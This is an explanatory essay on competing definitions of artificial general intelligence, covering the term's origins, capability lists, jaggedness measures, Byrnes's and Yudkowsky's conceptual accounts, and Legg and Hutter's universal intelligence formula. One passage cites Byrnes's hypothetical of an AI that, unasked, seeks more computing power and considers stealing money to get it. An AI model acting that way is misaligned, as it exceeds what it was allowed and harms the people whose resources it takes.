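# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: short conceptual accounts and lists of abilities

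## The term and what a definition of it is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose competence is broad rather than confined to one task. A chess program is narrow, however well it plays. People who use the term agree on this much but differ over how broad the competence must be, how it should compare with a human's, whether physical work counts, and whether a system must already have its abilities or only be able to acquire them. The disagreement matters in practice because leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some governments refer to it in their strategies.

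### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast to control. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that required a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain, but they had to be able to replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes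 this definition but leaves out the words "industrial or military", which makes it read more like psychology.

Gubrud's phrase did not catch on. Around 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a good title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "Real AI" seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it, and complained in a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that it lacked the pizazz of "Artificial Life". He learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

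The book defined an AGI loosely, as a system that has a "reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", solves varied complex problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one does not mention jobs or brains. Gubrud had already required that a system be able to acquire knowledge, and the book's definition also requires it to learn to solve problems that are new to it. The two founding definitions could therefore classify the same system differently. Suppose a system can do every job in industry and the army and can take in new facts, but cannot learn to solve any kind of problem it was not built for. It could meet Gubrud's definition but would fail Goertzel and Pennachin's last condition.

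The word "general" distinguished AGI from AI research on specific problems. Pei Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how mainstream AI turned from general-purpose systems to specific problems in the 1970s and 1980s. He writes that many AGI researchers see AGI as the original aim of AI, with a "G" added to set it apart. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in the Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everyone else's research, and points out that much of that "narrow" work later helped the field advance. Goertzel avoided the alternative term "strong AI" because it implied that existing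 systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

Neither "general" nor "intelligence" has a settled meaning. Wang distinguishes several readings of "general": able to solve every problem (which no AGI researcher proposes), every problem humans can solve, or every computable problem, or able at least to try any problem the system can represent. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. From these they built their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They did not think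 any definition was objectively correct, but they thought some were more concise, precise and general than others.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with AGI, and jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* traces how they developed around it. Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In its strong form, it means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, though some surveys define it more weakly. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever abilities it lacks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

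### Ideas, lists and procedures

A concept is different from its operationalization, which is a procedure for deciding whether something falls under the concept. For example, a doctor's concept of fever is a temperature raised by illness, and "above 38°C" is a rule for deciding who has one. A healthy runner who finishes a race at 38.5°C meets the rule but has no fever, so the doctor faults the rule rather than the concept. The psychologist Edwin Boring ignored this difference when he wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Under his definition the tests can't be wrong, because it gives up the idea they were supposed to measure.

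Short definitions of AGI leave much undecided about which systems qualify. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. Two careful people can accept this definition and still disagree about whether a particular system is AGI because they fill in those details differently.

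Some writers offer a short conceptual account, a definition of a sentence or two, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes does. They support it with what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called an intuition pump, a short imagined case meant to draw out a judgement about a concept. Bertrand Russell supplied a simple one. A man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and he correctly believes that it is three o'clock. Most people say he doesn't know that it is three o'clock, so knowledge must be more than true belief. The case doesn't provide a test for knowledge, though, and it contains no argument to persuade a reader who thinks the man does know.

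Others write a capability list, which defines AGI as meeting a stated standard on each of several named abilities. Burnell and colleagues name ten, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to test each separately against a sample of adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, combines its scores into a single total, which is 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. A list gives people something to check, but it is only as good as its entries and the tests behind them. Burnell and colleagues present theirs as a starting point, since some human abilities may be irrelevant to machines and machines may have others that humans lack. A third approach, closer to Gubrud's, defines AGI by the work a system can do instead of by its abilities.

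### Why uneven abilities make the choice matter

If machine abilities had all improved at the same pace, the choice among these approaches would matter little. A system would have shown the listed abilities, done the jobs and satisfied the thought experiments at about the same time, so choosing one definition over another would have changed a forecast only slightly.

AI systems instead have a jagged profile of abilities, far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. The word "jagged" goes back to a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the experiment found that AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner gives a simpler example. Leading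 models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions, yet struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Individual examples like this soon become outdated, but the unevenness has lasted longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes general-purpose systems as excelling on difficult benchmarks while failing at some basic tasks.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to put a number on it. For each task *i*, take the model's score *x*, subtract the human average *μ* and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

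z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

They cap extreme values, for example at 3 standard deviations in either direction, so that one superhuman skill cannot dominate the index. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the capped scores across all tasks. A model that is better than people by the same amount on every task, or worse by the same amount, scores zero. People's abilities are uneven too, but the measure treats the typical human pattern as flat, so a model counts as jagged only where its pattern differs from ours.

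Their worked example uses a competition mathematics exam (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1):

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better on both tasks, and its performance is more even. With only two tasks, *J* is half the difference between the two scores. The human comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics baseline comes from experts. Morris and colleagues offer the figures to illustrate the method, and the figures cannot show whether AI performance in general is becoming more even.

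Toner suspects it may not, or not soon. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which favours mathematics and code over business strategy or planning an event. A model can also be given a codebase as input, but not an office's unwritten knowledge of whom to ring about an exception. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a great deal in the meantime.

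*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that "expert level at all tasks" remains a coherent standard for a jagged system, one with uneven abilities, which has just not met it yet. But a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very near that standard or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent are. The philosopher Susan Schneider has criticized the familiar picture in which AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superintelligent, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on her criticism. A system can be superhuman at some tasks without ever having been human-level at all of them, and it then meets some definitions of AGI years before others.

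### Whether evidence could settle the matter

Some scholars doubt that further evidence about AI systems will end the argument. They borrow an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that certain concepts are essentially contested, meaning that people dispute their proper use endlessly, the disputes are genuine, and people cannot resolve them by reasoning. Art is a standard example. Calling something art partly describes it and partly rates it, and people who agree on every detail of an object can still disagree about the rating.

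Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find the same mixture in "intelligence", and so in AGI. A definition built on economically valuable work, for instance, ranks paid work above other kinds before anyone has tested a machine. Aguilera Briones applies Gallie's idea by name but claims only a partial fit, and leaves open whether the disputants share an exemplar, a model case they are all trying to live up to. If they do not, they may be using one word for several things, and could end the dispute by using a different word for each. The human mind is a plausible exemplar. Wang describes AGI projects as taking human intelligence as their common source and then copying different aspects of it: the brain's structure, outward behaviour, problem-solving, a set of mental functions, or some underlying principle.

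In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a book-length study of Gallie, Pennanen (2021) judges that attempts to establish that such concepts exist have arguably failed. Even if they have, the argument about AGI needs only the weaker claim that rival definitions measure different things and reflect different priorities, and the 1997 and Goertzel–Pennachin definitions are enough to show that.

If the claim is right, researchers will not find out which definition is true by waiting for a more capable model. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should pursue several specific goals instead of AGI, and Toner is among those who would drop the term. A less drastic response is to keep the definitions and judge each by how well it serves a particular purpose.

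### Four tests for a definition

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, judges definitions of intelligence by four requirements taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1950 Carnap wanted to replace the vague everyday notion of probability with an exact one, and he first set out what a good replacement would need. Chen (2026) has since used the same requirements to compare six definitions of intelligence. They apply to AGI with little change.

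- **Fit with existing use.** The definition should cover most of what people already mean. Wang would reject a definition of intelligence that excluded ordinary humans, one that made non-human intelligence impossible, or one that let in a program for sorting numbers.
- **Exactness.** It should draw a sharp boundary or, where the thing comes in degrees, say how to find the degree. Defining intelligence by "mind" or "thinking" only moves the vagueness elsewhere.
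- **Fruitfulness.** It should help people do or discover something.
- **Simplicity.** It should be no more complicated than it has to be. In Carnap's own wording, which *Working Definition* reproduces, this ranks last and gives way to the other three.

The tests conflict, since making an everyday word more precise usually means departing from how people use it. Wang concedes that researchers weigh the four tests differently, with no neutral way to set the weights.

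Fruitfulness is the only criterion that cannot be judged until someone names a purpose. Carnap's example was "fish". The word once covered whales, and zoologists narrowed it because the narrower class supports more general truths about anatomy and descent. Someone regulating what boats may catch could reasonably want whales included. The test for fruitfulness also depends on purpose. Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it figures in many general laws, while Wang, who builds AI systems, wants a definition that specifies which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. His preferred definition, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", may serve a builder well, but it gives a forecaster little to predict a date for.

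In arguments about AGI, the purposes of a definition that matter most are forecasting and safety research. Forecasters need a definition exact enough that people on both sides of a bet would recognize the event when it happened, and the event must be one that other things depend on, such as employment or the pace of research. Safety researchers need to know which abilities would make a system dangerous or hard to control, early enough to prepare. They may accept a less exact definition if it directs them to the right abilities.

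## Short accounts: a general intelligence can work out what it was never taught

Steven Byrnes defines an AGI as a system that can work out how to do a task it couldn't do at first, however many or few skills it already has. The definition appears in a comment on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a July 2025 essay published on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Byrnes has argued there for versions of this idea since at least 2022.

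The best argument for this account is that human abilities have grown since 1700 while human brains have stayed much the same. People today can program computers, fly aeroplanes and sequence genes. A list of human abilities written in 1700 would omit all three, although people already had the capacity to develop them. Byrnes makes a similar point in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), noting that humans invented language, mathematics, science and the world economy with nobody to copy from. A list of abilities therefore records what general intelligence has produced so far. A machine could learn many of those abilities by imitation and still be unable to develop new ones.

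In *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes explains that the "general" in AGI allows exceptions, as it does in "in general, Boston has nice weather", unlike the "general" in a general proof. A system could still be an AGI even if there were one thing it could never learn to do.

### Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, reaches a similar idea by comparing humans with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet they learn far more kinds of things, including some that evolution cannot have prepared them for, such as special relativity and the engineering of skyscrapers. Yudkowsky infers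 that some set of factors in the human brain produces a very widely applicable ability to learn, which he calls general intelligence.

He deliberately leaves the factors unnamed. The definition identifies something that needs explaining, so people can use it whether they credit language or brain size. It is also comparative. Byrnes reports that Yudkowsky suggests reading "general intelligence" as short for "Significantly More Generally Applicable Intelligence". Humans are not perfectly general, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though calculus is in an objective sense the easier problem.

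Yudkowsky then separates general intelligence from human-level intelligence. The two are easy to confuse because humans are the only known species with general intelligence. But evolution also gave humans specialized talents for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine without these talents might be weaker than a human mind overall and still be able to learn a very wide range of subjects. Conversely, a program can play superhuman Go without being general. On this view, "human-level AI" and "AGI" name different things, which could arrive years apart.

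The comparison with chimpanzees does not prove this conclusion. Chimpanzees also learn, so someone could accept every fact in the comparison and still describe humans as much more intelligent but hardly more general. Yudkowsky's account also depends on how much different tasks have in common. Driving a red car takes the same ability as driving a blue one, while playing noughts and crosses seems to have little to do with recognizing cats. If most important tasks are as closely related as driving the two cars, a system that masters some will be close to mastering the rest. If most are as unrelated as playing the game and recognizing cats, AI could keep improving one domain at a time without anyone building a general learner.

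The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that intelligence is a single capacity. She told Scientific American that cognitive abilities can be in tension: young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Her view is compatible with Yudkowsky's account, which refers to a set of factors rather than one. It also suggests that "figuring things out" may be several abilities, and that a system could be strong in some and weak in others.

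### Byrnes's thought experiments

*“Artificial General Intelligence”: an extremely brief FAQ* (2024) contains Byrnes's best-known example, a hypothetical AI that is given seed capital and asked to found a company. The AI does this as skilfully as the most competent and experienced human chief executive who works only remotely. Millions of copies can do the same in parallel, and each costs $0.10 an hour to run.

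Most readers will think that many people would want such a system, and that it would be very unlike a chatbot. Byrnes was answering someone who doubted that there was any demand for this kind of AI, which explains why the case includes a low price, a huge number of copies and world-class skill. What matters for his definition, though less obvious, is that nobody can list in advance everything a founder will have to do. The founder has to discover what customers want, whom to hire, and what to do when a supplier fails. In 2022 Byrnes suggested asking any successful founder to list everything they had needed to figure out.

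The protein case isolates that feature better. Byrnes was replying to the neuroscientist Blake Richards, who doubted that any one system could predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's visit. Byrnes thought Richards was picturing a machine with all those skills built in. Suppose instead that you ask an AI as general as a very competent human to predict how a protein folds, which it does not know how to do. It downloads AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape. If AlphaFold does not exist, the AI reads the papers and textbooks and tries to invent it. The case suggests that a system can lack a skill when you ask for it and still be able to do the job, because it notices what it lacks and finds or builds it.

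Downloading AlphaFold is much easier than inventing it, as a commenter illustrated in 2022 with a question about what one protein in a horse herpesvirus does. A language model could already name the right analysis tools and explain how to use them, but it could not run them. Models can now run such tools with a suitable harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Only the second half of Byrnes's case, where no tool exists, is still a demanding test.

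Byrnes extends the argument with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. He imagines giving the young von Neumann the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years to build a system that predicts protein folding. He then imagines starting again, this time giving him a robotics lab and money for technicians and asking for a robot traffic guard. The third request is for a factory that makes new materials. Byrnes answers "maybe" to whether von Neumann could do each one, and that is enough for his argument because Richards had said that no system would ever do all these things. Folding proteins and directing traffic have almost no expertise in common, but working out what kind of system would do each job, and then building it, is much the same work.

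The FAQ also has a two-column diagram that contrasts AI like today's but better with something like the arrival of a new intelligent species. Byrnes's examples for the second column include inventing science from scratch, collaborating on the scale of a civilization, and operating robots skilfully by remote control after very little practice. Byrnes wants readers to conclude that experience with chatbots is a poor guide to such systems.

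Comparing AGI to a new species implies more than the ability to learn, however. Byrnes describes an AI that wants to invent a better solar cell, realizes that more computing power would help, sees that it needs money, and considers stealing it. Nobody suggested any of those steps, and the example is alarming because the AI pursues its goal in whatever way works. A system that could learn anything but acted only on request would meet the one-sentence definition without resembling a new species. Other writers state the extra requirements explicitly. Seth Herd's *Real AGI* adds autonomy to reasoning and learning, and Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficient AI could keep going without people.

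Byrnes compares AGI to skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants to answer the common claim that new technologies take a long time to spread through an economy. He says that such immigrants fit in immediately and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* to argue that companies were slow to adopt AI because the models lacked necessary abilities. The comparison works because immigrants learn a new workplace themselves, without people having to rearrange it around them as they must for a tool.

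Byrnes's longer definition requires less than his examples suggest. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025) defines AGI as a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can autonomously do the kinds of things "ambitious human adults" do, such as founding companies, doing research and learning new skills. He repeated this definition in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (August 2025), and added that a language model left to run a company for years would "crash and burn". He was judging the models of 2025, so his claim is little evidence about those of late 2026.

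### Geniuses in a sealed data centre

The 2026 essay contains Byrnes's strictest case. He borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and imagines a country of actual geniuses sealed off from the outside world, living in a virtual reality for the equivalent of 100 years. By the end, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes asks whether language models would do the same. They could not succeed by copying, because nothing can enter from outside.

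Byrnes thinks that the models would fail if their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed. In his terms they would lack "real" continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge or skill after training has ended. He explains why with another thought experiment. Train a language model on text from which you have removed everything about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Then give it linear algebra textbooks to read as part of its input, and ask it to solve problems that go beyond them. He predicts that it could not, for the following reasons:

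1. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes its input through a fixed number of layers.
2. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another. Nobody can understand eigenvectors, for instance, without first understanding how to multiply matrices.
3. Understanding the subject from nothing therefore takes more consecutive steps than a single pass contains.
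4. Taking notes does not help, because the model comes to its own notes as unprepared as it came to the textbook. A student's brain changes while she reads, so she understands her notes when she returns to them.

A commenter disputes the fourth step, arguing that the model could write a clearer explanation than the textbook's, which later passes could absorb quickly and build on. Further training could teach the model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading. The commenter concedes that current models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient, but adds that AI may not need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote, but unlike most intuition pumps, it can be run and could show that its author is wrong.

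Another commenter asks why giving a model a database of new knowledge would not count as learning. Byrnes replies by imagining Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, who is given a database with the contents of a thousand textbooks and told to invent a cheaper LIDAR, a device that measures distance with lasers. Grog looks up an entry on laser safety but does not know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was any use to him. The commenter answers that textbooks explain how ideas connect as well as listing facts, and that a language model, unlike Grog, already understands a great deal. Byrnes accepts the difference but says that a modern person who woke in 2100, among sciences nobody has yet invented, would be as helpless as Grog.

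Grog is a persuasive example of the difference between having information and understanding it, but the example does not show that understanding has to be in the weights. If a model with fixed weights and a large store of notes founded a new science, it would have figured out something it did not know, so it would count as AGI by Byrnes's own one-sentence definition. Byrnes's argument about weights is best read as a prediction about which machines will meet that definition.

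The distinction affects how to read public claims of progress, because two people could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it learns continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever regard the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle, that Amodei thinks the problem may be easier than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Amodei has suggested letting models take in longer inputs, which Byrnes would not count as a solution.

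### Changing one detail at a time

Dennett advised varying the details of an intuition pump to see which ones the verdict depends on. The company case prompts two verdicts at once, one about what the AI is and one about how much it would matter, and they depend on different details.

| Change to the company case | Is the AI still working out what it was never taught? | Would it still transform the economy? |
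|---|---|---|
| It takes a century to build one company | Yes | Probably not |
| Each copy costs $10,000 an hour | Yes | Much less |
| People sign papers and meet clients on its instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An experienced founder takes over whenever it gets stuck | Doubtful | Partly |
| Every company is an online T-shirt shop | Doubtful | Only in that trade |

Price and speed do not affect whether the system is general. The ten-cent figure is Byrnes's guess, based on how much calculation a human brain does. At that price a million copies would cost $100,000 an hour, which makes the case startling, but a founder who charged a thousand times more could learn just as well. Byrnes lists speed and copying as ways an AI could go beyond von Neumann, separately from von Neumann's ability to figure things out.

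Human help counts against an AI only when it supplies understanding the AI lacks. Chief executives rely on lawyers and accountants, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Similarly, if an AI cannot write good advertising copy but can train a second AI to resemble the advertising executive David Ogilvy, Byrnes would "absolutely 100% call that an AGI". The first AI recognizes what it lacks and arranges to get it. If a human founder has to notice the problem and rescue the company, the founder is doing what the definition requires of the AI.

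The T-shirt shop shows a weakness in the case, because Byrnes never says what kind of company the AI founds or what it already knows about the trade. If its training data included thousands of accounts of similar shops, it might succeed mostly from memory. Byrnes himself distinguishes memory from learning when he discusses programming. One commenter pointed out that models now do programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, which seems to involve some learning along the way. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of reading day and night, could do those tasks without learning anything new.

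That answer may be right, but if a critic can attribute every success to memory, no success will ever count as figuring something out. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem by fixing in advance what the model has seen. The company case would need a similar restriction before we could learn much from its result.

### Whether the two columns differ only in degree

A commenter on the FAQ sees no contradiction between "like today's AI but better" and "a new intelligent species". If language models get longer inputs, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning, the commenter thinks they will gradually come to look like a new species. Agency also comes in degrees, so the point at which a tool becomes an agent is subjective.

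Byrnes replies that he meant the diagram for the average ChatGPT user, not for this commenter. If asked to imagine a better ChatGPT, he says, that user will describe today's world with fewer made-up facts and better essays. He had already written in 2022 that there was no sharp line between the columns, though some systems clearly belong in the second.

This is a fair defence of the diagram as a way of correcting people's expectations. Day and night also differ in degree, and the words are still useful. But the diagram is incomplete as a definition, because something that comes in degrees needs a scale and the diagram doesn't have one. It also cannot show whether continued improvement leads from one column to the other. The commenter thinks it does, while Byrnes's argument about fixed weights is a reason to think a new method of learning will have to come first. They disagree about how AI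 will develop, and a better definition wouldn't settle that.

### Definitions that exclude most people

Byrnes's examples include the best chief executive on Earth and John von Neumann. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to standards like these. Human abilities vary so much that "anything a human can do on a computer" sounds like an ordinary requirement, but only a genius could meet it, and perhaps not even a genius, since nobody is world-class at everything. People then say that AI is far from "human level" when almost no humans reach that level either. The essay does not mention Byrnes, but its author replied to a comment that quoted his definition. The author agreed that AGI is about solving new problems, but objected that Byrnes demands this ability at the level of a genius.

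It proposes three lower thresholds. "Baby AGI" can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory or learning on the job. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. The essay said in July 2025 that baby AGI already existed and that weak AGI was almost here. It argues that under strict definitions, the public would notice this progress only very late.

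One reader reverses the essay's title, replying that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The reader argues that most people cannot do the things that make humanity remarkable. The reader adds that writers on AI risk for years used "AGI" to mean something powerful enough to threaten everyone, so people who know that literature will misunderstand anyone who uses the term for a system of average ability. The essay's author answers that the famous warnings, such as Nick Bostrom's book, were about superintelligence.

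The objection is stronger against Byrnes's examples than against his definition. Someone who has never run a business but manages to keep a small café going has worked out something nobody taught them, so the definition covers ordinary people as well as the world's best chief executive. Byrnes needs the experts for a different purpose, as his 2022 reply to another commenter shows. The commenter had suggested that if an unmotivated undergraduate who copies methods from similar problems has general intelligence, a future language model could have it with no major advance. Byrnes answered that it didn't matter whether GPT-3 counted as "general", because people could someday build a machine like von Neumann with goals of its own, and it would be dangerous whatever anyone called it.

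He therefore uses one word for both a kind of ability and a high level of that ability. With Yudkowsky's distinction between general and human-level intelligence, he could say that most people are general intelligences, and that the danger comes from machines with the same ability at a much higher level. This would also satisfy Wang's requirement that a definition of intelligence should not exclude ordinary humans.

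A commenter on the same essay proposes a more practical fix, which is to compare AI with the median human *after a month of training* in each task. The commenter's reason is that most people do not know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The essay's author largely agrees, provided that the AI gets the same training if it needs it. This standard includes ordinary people, and it tests what they and the machine can learn as well as what they already know.

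### What a vivid case cannot decide

None of Byrnes's cases identifies when a system becomes AGI. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argue that any definition that did so would be arbitrary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they hold that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence but that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". Humans have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

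This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a concept must have exact edges, since most useful concepts do not. It helps less with the systems people are arguing about, which are neither humans nor calculators. Chen and colleagues conclude that today's AI has general intelligence. *A bad definition of AGI*, an essay from late 2025, relies just as much on intuition and reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes a model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change had not been a good idea. A good hairdresser, the essay argues, would not give you exactly the haircut you asked for and then tell you that it looks awful. The essay treats it as obvious that GPT-5 lacks something most humans have, but admits that what it lacks is hard to name. Another vivid example is unlikely to settle a disagreement between people whose intuitions about similar systems differ.

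Short accounts have the advantage of staying close to what people already mean by "artificial general intelligence". *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* warns that most people never hear about a new technical definition, so when the media report that an AI has met it, people assume the AI has achieved what they always understood by the term. A short account also names no tests, so it is hard to satisfy by training for one.

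The main fault of Byrnes's definition is that it relies heavily on "not knowing how" without giving a way to establish it. Anyone applying the definition to a real model would have to find out what the model could already do at the start, how much help and practice it then received, and how far it got. François Chollet tries to make that comparison exact with a formal definition, which a talk published by AI Engineer summarizes as how efficiently a system learns new things.

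## Mathematical definitions, and the objection that no mind is general

Turning Byrnes's idea into a number requires deciding which problems count, how much each counts, and how to allow for what the system knew beforehand. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) answered the first two questions with a formula that covers every problem a computer could simulate. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) added an allowance for prior knowledge. Nobody can calculate either formula exactly, and both depend on choices that mathematics alone does not settle. Critics go further and argue that no mind, human or artificial, is general in any absolute sense.

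### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent repeatedly acts, and an environment returns an observation and a reward each time. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. A better agent keeps count of the results and changes its guess if the coins seem biased. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this form, because the environment determines what earns a reward and so sets the goal.

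An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, added up with a weight for each:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, and **Σ_μ** means "add up over all environments". The sum includes every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
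- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the resulting score.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence and want the score to reward it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the emphasis on good decisions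 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The argument has a gap because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe. It doesn't follow that success in a simple environment matters more than success in a complicated one, such as running a company.

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but its score is very low because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. A crude learner that records what followed each action, and usually repeats whichever action brought the most reward, scores higher. Its score rises further if it can remember two steps back, and again if it can plan two steps ahead. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and takes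 the action with the best expected result.

Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score on their measure, universal intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so they suggest that people might not score much higher than some machine learning programs. The measure therefore has no threshold for AGI. Using the human score as the threshold would not help much if that score turned out to be low.

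### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.125** | **0.094** |

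The specialist scores higher because environment A has about 80 percent of the total weight. If its one skill were in environment C, it would score only 0.001, and Deep Blue is in roughly that position. A measure meant to capture breadth can thus favour a narrow agent if the agent's skill is in a heavily weighted environment.

The length of the shortest program depends on which commands the language has built in, so in another language A might take 5 bits and B only 3. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.031 while the generalist's stayed at 0.094, which reverses their order even though both agents perform exactly as before.

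A well-known theorem limits the change in K from switching languages to the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That difference is negligible for the complexity of a very long file, but K is an exponent in the intelligence formula. The two-bit change in the toy case changes a weight fourfold, and a translator between real programming languages is far longer than two bits.

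Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the languages were simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be large if the choice of language is unrestricted. They constructed a language that gives most of the weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. In that language, the chosen policy earns almost the highest possible score, even if the policy is to do nothing. With a different language, AIXI can score close to zero.

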